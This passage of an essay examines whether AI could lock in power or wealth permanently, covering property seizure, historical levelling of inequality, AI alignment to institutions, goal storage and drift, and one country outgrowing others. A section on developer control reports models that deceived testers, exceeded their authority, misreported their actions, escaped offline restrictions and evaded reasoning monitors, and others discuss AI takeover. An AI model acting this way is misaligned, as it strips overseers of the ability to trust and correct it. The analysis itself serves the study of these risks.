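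When states seize property, their economies usually suffer later, because people stop investing and working hard when they expect to lose the results. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that AI systems loyal to whoever owned them would be just as productive after a seizure. If so, governments would lose one of their main practical reasons to respect property.

The weak point is the assumption that the AI systems would obey the state. If they obeyed their company in a dispute with the government, the owners might have an army after all. Alexander wants governments to check now whether companies instruct their AI to side with the company in such a dispute. The owners could also lose control to the AI itself. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that even if people began with all the capital, they would not by default stay in charge of a competitive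 AI economy. *Keeping capital is the challenge* raises a more ordinary problem. Once AI can easily produce convincing false information, owners may be unable to prove what they own or check that they are receiving what it earns.

Locked-in ownership could mean that the same families stay rich, or that a small group, whose members may change, owns nearly everything. Anyone predicting lock-in needs to specify which they mean, since the second could last much longer than the first. If a government seized everything, for example, the rich families would lose their wealth, but ownership would be even more concentrated.

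### How people reduced inequality in the past

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large reductions in inequality have come from mass warfare, violent revolution, state collapse and plague. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans, and English labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the following century because workers were scarce. In Japan, the richest 1% received about 20% of all income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945.

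Other researchers give peaceful change more credit. Piketty's *A Brief History of Equality*, which he discusses in Chicago Booth Review's *Thomas Piketty on Creating a More Equal Society* (2022), describes a long movement towards equality since the late eighteenth century. The economist Daniel Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that wealth in Western countries became more equal mainly because ordinary households bought homes and built up pensions, and much less because wars and taxes destroyed large fortunes. If Waldenström is right, AGI is a bigger threat to equality than Scheidel's history suggests, because most of those households saved out of their wages.

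| What reduced inequality | How it worked | After AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plague | Surviving workers could demand higher wages | Closed, because machines could replace the dead |
| Mass warfare | Fighting destroyed property, and governments that conscripted the poor taxed the rich | Partly open, though an army of robots needs no conscripts |
| Revolution | Rebels seized land and businesses | Closed if AI forces obey the government |
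| State collapse | The rich lost the state that protected them | Open for as long as states can collapse |
| Inheritance | Heirs divided estates and paid tax on them | Closed if owners stop dying |
| New industries | Newcomers overtook older fortunes | Mostly closed to people without capital |
| Saving from wages | Households bought homes and pensions | Closed if wages vanish and no public payment replaces them |
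| Taxation | Governments took from large fortunes and paid for public services | Open while people can elect a government that wants to do it |

New industries could still change which rich people were richest. Landowners dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution, and *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* quotes a comparison between them and people who would live off the work of AI. British landowners kept much of their land in the nineteenth century, but factories and railways made it a far smaller share of the country's wealth. A data centre owner's share could shrink in the same way if something replaced data centres, although the new wealth would probably go to another owner.

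That leaves taxation as the main peaceful route. A wealth tax can last long enough to work. Sweden had one from 1911 to 2007, and in the example above, a 2% tax kept for that long would close about 85% of the gap between each person's wealth and the average. But Sweden then abolished its tax, and the number of OECD countries with a net wealth tax fell from twelve in 1990 to four in 2017. Swedish voters can still elect a government that brings the tax back.

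## Would the AI systems stay loyal to what they were built to protect?

A government can replace its soldiers with robots and its tax inspectors with AI only if the new systems do what it wants. Voters who pass a wealth tax likewise need the AI that collects it to obey the law. *AGI and Lock-in* defines an AI system as aligned with an institution's goal if it is good at achieving that goal and fails only by accident. In the imagined state, an aligned system might mistakenly send fuel lorries down a flooded road, while a misaligned one might deliver the fuel to the protesters. The state could replace the fuel lost in the flood from its reserves, but misaligned systems could target the reserves too.

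Every government so far has had to rely on people, who also care about their own safety, status and families. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could eventually be more dependable, because designers could leave out competing desires, test it in a huge number of simulated crises and perhaps read its thoughts. But they admit that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling each other.

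### Why an easier kind of alignment might be enough

A company that sells AI has to align systems that may soon be more capable than its own staff, without falling behind its competitors. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution seeking lock-in would have an easier task, because roughly human-level AI would be enough for it. If the institution already dominated the world, it could also ban unaligned AI, so its own systems wouldn't have to be as fast or as cheap as unaligned ones. It could spend ten years studying a single model before putting that model in charge of anything.

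The AI's values could also be slightly wrong. An AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction might judge a few borderline cases differently from its builders, but that hardly matters if it stops the obvious violations and rarely interferes with anything else. An imperfect AI might even preserve a founder's wishes better than human heirs would. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation keeps 95% of the previous one's priorities. After 20 generations, about 36% of the founder's priorities would remain. An AGI that got a fifth of them wrong at the start but never changed would preserve 80%.

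Copying a human brain into a computer would transfer that person's goals in great detail, but people change their minds, and each copy would care about its own happiness. In MacAskill's example of a Politburo filled with copies of Stalin, every member might want Stalin's job. Finnveden and colleagues therefore focus on newly designed AI, which they also expect to arrive before brain copies.

However, an institution gets some of these advantages only after it becomes dominant. While it is still competing for power, it can't spend ten years studying one model, and it may have to use AI that it doesn't fully understand. So it may have to solve a harder version of the problem first, or get lucky.

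Finnveden and colleagues think that if people keep building more AI systems, and more capable ones, without learning to align them, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world. MacAskill adds, in an essay for Forethought, that AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. No constitution that people had chosen would survive, but their loss of power could still be permanent, so the chance that alignment fails should not much comfort anyone who fears lock-in.

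In a milder scenario, AI is too unreliable to run a police force and everyone can see it. Governments would then keep their human officers, who could still refuse orders. But governments would have to resist handing control to AI, which is hard when they expect their rivals to take that risk.

### How could anyone store a goal for a billion years?

In MacAskill's sketch of a constitution enforced by an AGI, the founders keep the original AGI in storage and reload it to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means. Police and military robots stop anyone from building robots that don't obey the constitution, and they refer disputes to the AGI.

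The founders store a mind because a text can't answer questions. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never saw. Before starting work, an AGI could spend a long time talking to the founders about difficult cases and keep a huge amount of data about the founders to help it predict what they would have said about other cases.

Computers occasionally corrupt what they store, but an institution can correct nearly all such errors by keeping several copies and comparing them. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, and once a year the institution resets every copy to whatever most of them contain. With three copies, an error can survive only if at least two go wrong in the same year:

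chance of failure = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about one in 3,400, and each further pair of copies makes failure roughly 30 times less likely. But this holds only if the copies fail independently. The last column of the table adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a fault that corrupts every copy at once.

| Copies | Yearly chance of failure, independent faults only | With a shared fault added |
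| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Finnveden did a similar calculation for real hardware in an online comment. He assumed that each bit of ordinary computer memory has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of an error each day. At that rate, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would have about 120,000 errors a day. If the institution stored each bit three times and reset the copies daily, about two million errors would go uncorrected over a billion years. If it stored each bit five times, the chance of even one uncorrected error in that time would be about one in 10,000.

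An earthquake would destroy all five copies in one building, so the institution also needs copies in different places. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster on any day, and replaces any destroyed site the next day. The probability that at least one site is intact at all times over the billion years is then 99.96%. Keeping 25 copies would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but trivial for a few important minds. Finnveden's estimate assumes that a working civilisation services the machines, since a hard drive left in a vault would decay.

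The AGI also has to think without making errors, and the same method works for this. The institution runs each step of a calculation on several machines and passes on the most common result. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion steps require about twice as much of it as a million.

### Would a perfect copy still give the right answer?

In 1791 Hamilton wanted Congress to create a national bank, and Madison argued that the Constitution gave it no power to do so. Twenty-five years later, as president, Madison signed a law creating a second national bank, partly because the country had accepted the first one for so long. A copy of Madison from 1791 would probably have struck down that law. An institution that wanted to follow Madison would have to decide whether he had learned something or drifted from his principles.

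Error correction can repair corrupted bits, but *AGI and Lock-in* points out that it can't protect an institution against changes that come from processing information correctly. An AI that governs has to keep learning about the world, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, what it learns could change them.

Suppose an AGI protects the rule that free elections take place every four years, and a week before an election somebody makes a million copies of a digital mind. The founders never considered whether such copies should vote. The institution could wake the original AGI, whose goals have had no chance to drift, but it would first have to explain what digital people are, and the explanation might sway the answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking many copies of the original and giving each a different summary, with the arguments in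 a different order. If 97 out of 100 copies agree, the institution has a fairly clear answer. If they split 55 to 45, the stored goal probably doesn't settle the question, and the institution could choose a safe option, such as keeping the new minds off the register until after this election.

The original can also supervise its successors. If it hears an honest summary of what a more experienced version wants, and is sure that this would break a rule the original never wanted broken, the experienced version has probably drifted. Ordinary AI officials wouldn't need to understand the whole constitution, since they could refer anything unfamiliar to a central interpreter. Supervisors would then only have to check that an official roughly knows what the interpreter would say and intends to follow it. But an error by the interpreter would spread to every official, so Finnveden and colleagues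 suggest having several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts on their answer.

If each of the imagined state's 100,000 AI officials had a 1% chance of drifting each year (an invented figure), about 1,000 would drift annually, and supervisors who caught 99% of them would miss about ten. Those ten would probably do little harm if each had drifted in a different direction. But if the same clever, mistaken argument had persuaded all ten, it might also persuade the other 99,990 and their supervisors, and a majority vote wouldn't help. This is like the shared fault in the table, and it is much harder to rule out than an earthquake striking five places on one day.

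Frequent resets would give each official less time to drift, but they would also erase what it had learned. An AI layer that returned to its original state every night would respond to each blockade as if it were the first, while the argument about speed requires it to learn from every challenge. The institution could pass on the lessons in a file, but the file could then change the official's goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose finding the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it a new skill, and then testing the result thoroughly. That might work well for repairing pumps, but it would be slower and less certain for a system that rewrites its own rules about policing.

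They conclude that it is more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. This claim is modest and based on general reasoning about what such institutions could do, since nobody has run one.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change greatly. Sweden, for example, fought wars across Europe in the seventeenth century and stayed out of both world wars in the twentieth. Software can also last forever, but Hanson says it "consistently rots". A program from 1995 may fail on a new computer even though every bit is intact, because the systems it relied on have changed.

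An AGI might keep its goals in a separate part of its mind, where learning couldn't change them. Hanson calls this "value modularity" and thinks there are many good reasons to doubt it. Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on it either. If AGI worked this way, storing the goals securely would be nearly enough to keep it loyal, and the institution could do without most of the resets and supervision.

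The disagreement is mostly about whether resets and supervision would work. The history of firms and nations can't settle that, because none of them had these tools. No company can wake its founder exactly as he was on the first day and ask him to inspect the current managers. But a founder who woke after fifty years might object to much of what the company was doing, including changes that had kept it in business. An institution that always listened to him would adapt badly to a new world, but its values could still change if it often overruled him.

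In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson reviews a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI's makers can infer almost nothing from its training about what it will want once it is much more powerful. Hanson replies that this argument is too broad, because it would also apply to any descendants whom culture or natural selection had changed. He doubts that training is so uninformative, and suggests that people might have a long time to react to AI's behaviour and reward what they like.

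Both positions are a problem for a ruler who wants his values to last forever. He can't give them to a powerful AI if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. If Hanson is right, he could pass on something like them, but he should expect them to change over time, as they would in human heirs.

The ruler could respond by avoiding whatever makes values change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could use simple AI systems to recognise arguments that had caused trouble before and keep them away from everyone else. It could also stop all work in philosophy, so that nobody would find out if its values were incoherent.

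Such a ban would be hard to enforce. An engineer who decides how much risk a new reactor may impose on people in the next century is partly doing philosophy, so the institution would have to restrict a good deal of engineering as well. At the extreme, it could halt technology and social change, which would leave almost nothing new to interpret but would also mean giving up new medicines and defences. After a century, a society that grew by 2% a year would be about seven times richer than one that had stopped growing. If the institution halted technology before people learned to leave Earth, they would be stuck here, and in one or two billion years changes in the Sun will kill all complex life on the planet. A ruler who cares only about the next few thousand years could ignore the Sun, but he could safely stop development only if no rival was moving ahead.

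Resets may also be morally objectionable. Repeatedly erasing a human mind would be a serious wrong. Finnveden and colleagues don't settle whether the same is true of AI, but they think designers might be able to build systems that resets wouldn't harm.

An institution could also refuse to accept these drawbacks and keep thinking about ethics. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that everyone who does this might eventually reach much the same conclusions, whatever views they started with. In that case, only institutions that had stopped asking certain questions could lock in distinctive values.

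### How reliably developers control AI now

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It tended to exceed its authority without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done.

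Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports another improvement in the model, which was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to build a system that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. An AI layer that had to keep fuel moving during a blockade would need to do both.

Containment has also failed at times. In September a different OpenAI model, still in training, got around restrictions that should have kept it offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's new precautions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of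 that statement, says that OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, now trains such models without a live internet connection, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to safety documentation quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well on most alignment tests as its last released predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores may mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models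 improve.

This matters for *AGI and Lock-in*, which relies heavily on testing. Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers at least as capable as the AI will notice anything that could reveal to it that it is being tested. Human testers may soon fall short of that standard, if they haven't already. Even a capable tester can't simulate everything, and an AI could behave well until it saw something no tester could have produced. Finnveden and colleagues suggest looking inside the AI for its intentions, or altering its beliefs so that it thinks the test situation is real. They think it more likely than not that a determined institution could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this.

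Outsiders have begun to investigate some of these questions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Another, Goodfire, will analyse models while they are still in training. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

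None of this shows that alignment is impossible. OpenAI caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it and had a replacement on sale within two months. OpenAI is also trying to align new models every few months while competing for customers, whereas Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that could take decades and accept slow, expensive AI. But GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor and harder to keep within its limits, which is evidence against assuming that control improves automatically with capability. The period before anyone is dominant also looks more dangerous, because people would then have to rely on AI built under this kind of competitive pressure.

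A dominant institution could also choose caution where OpenAI has to compromise, using AI that stops and asks for permission whenever it is unsure, even if this made the AI worse at finishing its work. But in the imagined state, a fuel system that waited for a human official to approve each new route would lose much of its head start over the protesters. Another AI could answer almost at once, but the institution would then be relying on that AI's loyalty.

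## Would opponents and rival states have the same tools?

The argument about speed assumes that the protesters at the fuel depot have no AI of their own and so need three weeks to bring in other workers. How much time AI would save them depends on what takes up those three weeks.

Suppose the protesters spend two weeks planning the strike, translating appeals into four languages and working out how to feed the strikers' families. They spend a third week in meetings, deciding whether they trust one another enough to go ahead. AI might do the first two weeks' work in an hour but would shorten the meetings much less, so organising would take about seven days instead of 21.

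This makes no difference if the lorries are running again by evening. But if the protesters had wrecked the pumps and the repair took ten days, AI would turn a hopeless blockade into one that might work. To be as safe as before, the institution would have to finish the repair in less than a week. The part that depends on people can be quick when they are already furious, as in Nepal, where the protesters needed only two days.

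### What AI could do for an opposition

A government that pays everybody's income can end a strike by stopping the payments. Strikers have traditionally needed a union with money and staff to get by without income. With AI, a few volunteers could keep the accounts of a strike fund, match 50,000 families with donated food and plan the deliveries. They would still need the food itself and drivers who could get it past the police.

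AI could make it harder for a government's opponents to trust each other. Suppose one in ten of the people who contact an underground group works for the police. A group that accepts ten of them has a 35% chance of containing no informer. If the government ran enough convincing fake accounts to make up half the contacts, that chance would drop to about 0.1%. The group could avoid fake accounts by going back to meeting in person, but it would then lose much of the time that AI had saved.

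Fear is a separate problem, and software might help with the fear of acting alone. Suppose 10,000 people would each strike if the other 9,999 did. They could sign an encrypted pledge, with software that kept their names secret until all 10,000 had signed and then notified everyone at once. Strikers could still go to prison, and people would want to know who was running the pledge before they signed it.

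Researchers have tested AI's ability to persuade people much more thoroughly than its ability to organise them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters raised ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI raised them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

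The advantage seems to have come from how much the AI could write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent about eight hours training against it.

The participants risked nothing by changing their minds, so the results are weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into an illegal strike. Many people under an unpopular government already dislike it and are waiting for others to act, so they don't need persuading. The government could also use the same AI persuaders, and it could contact everyone directly because it would have their phone numbers. If the advantage comes from the volume of messages, the side that can run more AI probably gains more.

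### Who can get the models

Opponents who use a company's AI over the internet can lose access if the government orders the company to cut them off. An open-weight model is harder to take away, because its developer publishes the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It was slightly wider than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

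The four-month estimate of the lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by skill. An October finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which an opposition might need more than most other capabilities.

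For persuasion, opponents could probably download something good enough already. The AI systems that beat the debaters included Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both score lower on Epoch AI's index than Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. (The index measures general capability, so this is only a rough guide to how persuasive Kimi would be.)

A lag of a few months would matter more if AI progress sped up. If progress were ten times as fast, a model four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at today's pace. Companies could also stop publishing their best models. Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, so dissidents elsewhere depend partly on what Chinese companies choose to release and what Beijing allows. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but it would become outdated.

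Running a model is harder than downloading it. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, just holding it in memory would take 35 Nvidia H100 chips. At the median rental price of $3.39 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $119 an hour, or roughly $1 million a year. A large movement could afford this, since one installation can serve many people, but the police would know where to find the data centre.

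### Why the same model doesn't give equal power

Suppose the government and the protesters use the same model, but the government runs a million copies and the protesters run a thousand. The extra copies let the government study a thousand times as many places where a blockade might happen and prepare for each, even though they won't make any one plan a thousand times better. The government's copies can also read tax records, phone locations and police reports. Even if the protesters' copies produce a brilliant plan for occupying a ministry, the protesters might be unable to get past the armed robots guarding it.

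Encryption is an exception. A cheap phone can encrypt a message that all of a government's computers together could not decrypt. The government can still tamper with the phone or threaten its owner, but neither depends on having more computing power.

Computing power is scarce, and a few companies own a great deal of it. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, yet demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, whoever controls the data centres decides who gets to use them, and would probably give an opposition low priority.

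*AGI and Lock-in* assumes an even greater imbalance. The dominant institution it describes has no military or economic rival, and its loyal AI systems far outnumber people and disloyal AI systems combined. Opponents so heavily outnumbered would gain little from having AI too.

It is harder to say whether any institution would meet this condition. A country with a comparable army could overthrow the government, however well the government controls its own people. A country with a comparable economy could build as many AI systems, and perhaps better ones. If chips are too scarce for the government to make as many loyal AI systems as it wants, it has to leave some things unguarded. The government might still last a very long time in any of these cases, but the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* would no longer show that it could.

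Hacking is Finnveden and colleagues' main reason for doubting that even a dominant institution could stay in control. They suggest that an attack might cause worldwide damage if power were centralised but not if it were spread out. A six-month lead in cyber capabilities would help the institution, provided it used that time to find and fix the flaws that its opponents' tools were about to discover.

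### Invasion, refuge and example

In January 1979 the Vietnamese army drove the Khmer Rouge out of Cambodia's capital. Three months later the Tanzanian army did the same to Idi Amin in Uganda. Both regimes had killed huge numbers of their own people and might have lasted much longer without hostile neighbours.

Other countries can also shelter a regime's opponents. Ayatollah Khomeini spent the last months of the Shah's rule in a village outside Paris, and his supporters copied recordings of his speeches onto cassettes and passed them around Iran. A modern exile could do much more if a friendly government lent him computing power in a data centre. His followers at home would need only a connection to use it. The regime could cut off the internet, as Tanzania did in 2025, but it would also have to find every satellite receiver.

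The example of a richer neighbour can also unsettle a regime, as Caplan argues happened in the Soviet Union. But MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, thinks a dictator after AGI would probably rule people designed to approve of him. News that people abroad are richer might not bother them.

Rivals don't always want to help each other's dissidents, either. MacAskill thinks two countries could sign a treaty and have AGI enforce it indefinitely, as long as each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey the treaty. He mentions avoiding war and economic conflict, which are good reasons to sign, but two dictators could use the same method to promise never to shelter each other's opponents.

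### Could strong defences freeze a divided world?

Lock-in doesn't strictly require one power to rule the world. MacAskill points out in the same Forethought essay that a country could lock in its institutions at home and then hold on to its share of global power. This would be easiest if defence took far fewer resources than attack, which scholars of international relations call defence dominance. Even weak states could then survive next to strong ones, and borders would stop changing through conquest.

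Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways around them. MacAskill argues that such an advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it at technological maturity, when no new weapons are left to invent. The division of territory at that point might then last indefinitely. He thinks this is most plausible in space, where settlers might be able to defend a whole star system. A great deal would then depend on whether the first owners got their stars by arriving first, by winning an auction or in some fairer way.

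In such a world, a locked-in dictatorship would still have free neighbours. They couldn't invade, but they could take in refugees and broadcast across the border, if the dictatorship let anyone leave or listen. A divided world would therefore be less thoroughly locked in than one under a world government, though people inside the dictatorship could find it just as hard to escape.

### How a small lead could grow

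A divided world might also not stay divided. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether the leader in AI could come to dominate economically without attacking anyone, though he calls his conclusions speculative.

If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative size never changes. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both grow by 3% a year it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks growth after AGI might instead get faster as an economy gets larger, because output could pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. In his simplest version, with no trade and no copying of technology, a country that starts with output Y<sub>0</sub> has this output after t years:

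Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

Here k is a constant that determines how strongly size speeds up growth. The table applies the formula to a leader that starts with 60 units of output and a rival that starts with 40, with k set at 0.001. At first, the leader grows at 6% a year and the rival at 4%. For comparison, the last column shows what happens if both grow at a steady 5%.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share | Leader's share if both grow at 5% |
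| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 60% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 60% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% | 60% |

The rival loses only a little ground for ten years, then becomes irrelevant in less than seven more. Under the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite shortly after the last row. Physical limits would have to slow its growth before then, and the leader wins only if they take effect late enough.

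Trade makes it harder for a single country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded freely with one another and grew as a single bloc, they would outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise from AI would take the United States to about 70%. That figure makes sense if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, since a 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

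Davidson takes copying more seriously as an objection. Countries that are behind can adopt inventions without discovering them, which is how Japan and China once grew much faster than the United States. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If their AI taught German factories to build robots, the robots would be in Germany, and so would much of the knowledge needed to build more. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort that would make the leading country poorer for a while. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power, or an alliance trying to leave its authoritarian rivals behind, might make that effort.

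A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong replies that secrets would leak much less once AI did the research, because no human employees would know them. This seems right about leaks through spies and former employees, but it is less convincing about products, since a rival can buy a robot and take it apart.

Even a huge lead could be temporary, because the leader would run out of things to invent and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of world output when it claimed 90% of the rest of that energy would keep its advantage after its technology stopped improving.

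He also considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. If it had $1 trillion worth of machines that could double their number every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He thinks this unlikely, partly because he expects machines to take about a year to double just after AGI, and partly because the government would have strong reasons to intervene.

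### Doubts about a single takeover

Hanson has long been sceptical that anybody would pull so far ahead. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that immortality doesn't let anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine immortals competing with each other. He adds that biologists until recently thought bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. In his view, the only scenario in MacAskill's 2022 book that could produce a takeover is one where a single AI improves itself too quickly for anyone else to respond, which he considers unlikely.

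Davidson's essay describes another way for one country to pull ahead of its rivals, which takes years of faster growth instead of one sudden jump. But it works only if the leader can stop others from copying it, and few countries have managed that for long. Hanson also worries that a world authority strong enough to restrain competition between countries could well lock in its own values itself.

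Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the danger of a runaway lead more seriously. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he drew the same contrast between steady and accelerating growth and described a worse case, in which one developer makes a sudden leap and uses it to find every further improvement first. But he thinks forecasters often forget that everyone else would be improving too.

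Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one version, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin replies that if technology can cover prairies with factories by then, as the scenario supposes, the second-best AI could surely install air filters and virus detectors in people's buildings. He estimates that such measures could cut the spread of airborne diseases 10- to 20-fold. He also expects software to become much harder to hack once developers can use AI to find bugs before release, and he wants people to have AI on their own devices that warns them when another AI is manipulating them. These defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because even a risk of failure gives attackers a reason not to try.

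Kokotajlo (2025) says in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that a six-month lead would probably be too big for the defenders to overcome, and that power would already be too concentrated. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Davidson disagrees in the same discussion. He argues that robots and factories take years to build, so being six months behind in software might not be decisive. Open-weight models now lag the leading models by four to seven months, close to the range they were discussing, but Kokotajlo was describing a period when AI would be improving much faster than it is now.

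Buterin concedes that defence becomes unrealistic if one side gets far ahead. He also says his defences depend on the leading AI not controlling every local police force, not being able to hack everybody else's systems at once, and not dominating what people read and hear. Independent countries could plausibly meet these conditions, but a town inside the imagined state could not, because the government already runs its police, networks and news.

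## Would an AI-run institution be resilient or brittle?

A state that ran its police, networks and news on one set of AI systems would have great power over a town, but a single fault could stop all three at once. Whether such a state counts as resilient depends partly on how "resilience" is defined.

An institution can be resilient in three ways. If a flood knocks out a fuel depot, the institution might have it working again by evening, or close it for good and supply the district by rail instead. The third kind of resilience is the ability to survive shocks that nobody planned for, such as the unprecedented loss of every satellite signal that the lorries steer by.

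A system can have one of these abilities without the others. In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling described Canadian forests that swing violently between regrowth and plagues of budworm, an insect that kills fir trees. These forests do not return quickly to their old state, but they persist.

The argument about speed shows at most that an institution could quickly regain control after a disruption it can detect and repair. The AI layer might also be good at keeping fuel and pensions flowing by changing its own rules, but a government that survives by rewriting its constitution hasn't locked in that constitution. Fast repairs of familiar faults, however many, are very weak evidence about how the institution would handle an unfamiliar one. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a broader case, since distant backups and overwhelming force would help against many shocks that nobody predicted.

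### How optimisation can make a system fragile

Suppose the owner of a 100-hectare forest can afford nine firebreaks. If she spaces them evenly, they make ten blocks of 10 hectares, and each fire burns one block. But 99% of fires start in the northern half, so she uses one firebreak to separate north from south and the other eight to cut the north into nine small blocks. The average fire now burns 6 hectares instead of 10. Then the weather changes, fires start in the south, and each one burns 50 hectares.

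Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* gives a general account of systems like this. Design or natural selection makes them efficient and robust against the hazards they were built or evolved to handle, but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected hazards. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of an organism that copes well with changes in its environment but dies when a microbe or toxin damages the mechanism that regulates its responses. The AI layer is the equivalent mechanism in the imagined state.

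Carlson and Doyle also connect this kind of design with power laws, in which small failures are common and enormous ones are rare but not negligible. For example, if the chance that a failure is at least n times the size of the smallest is 1/n, about one failure in a thousand will be at least a thousand times that size. A government could easily handle hundreds of disruptions and still not know how it would handle one that large.

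An optimised system need not be fragile. The forest owner's plan works better than evenly spaced firebreaks only if more than 90% of fires start in the north, so an owner who was unsure about that would do better to space them evenly. An AI layer could also move its defences after the first southern fire, provided the state could withstand losing half the forest. But a government competing with rivals, or trying to save money, would be tempted to prepare only for what usually happens.

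### When every copy fails together

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't start couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled roughly 7,000 flights and took about five days to recover.

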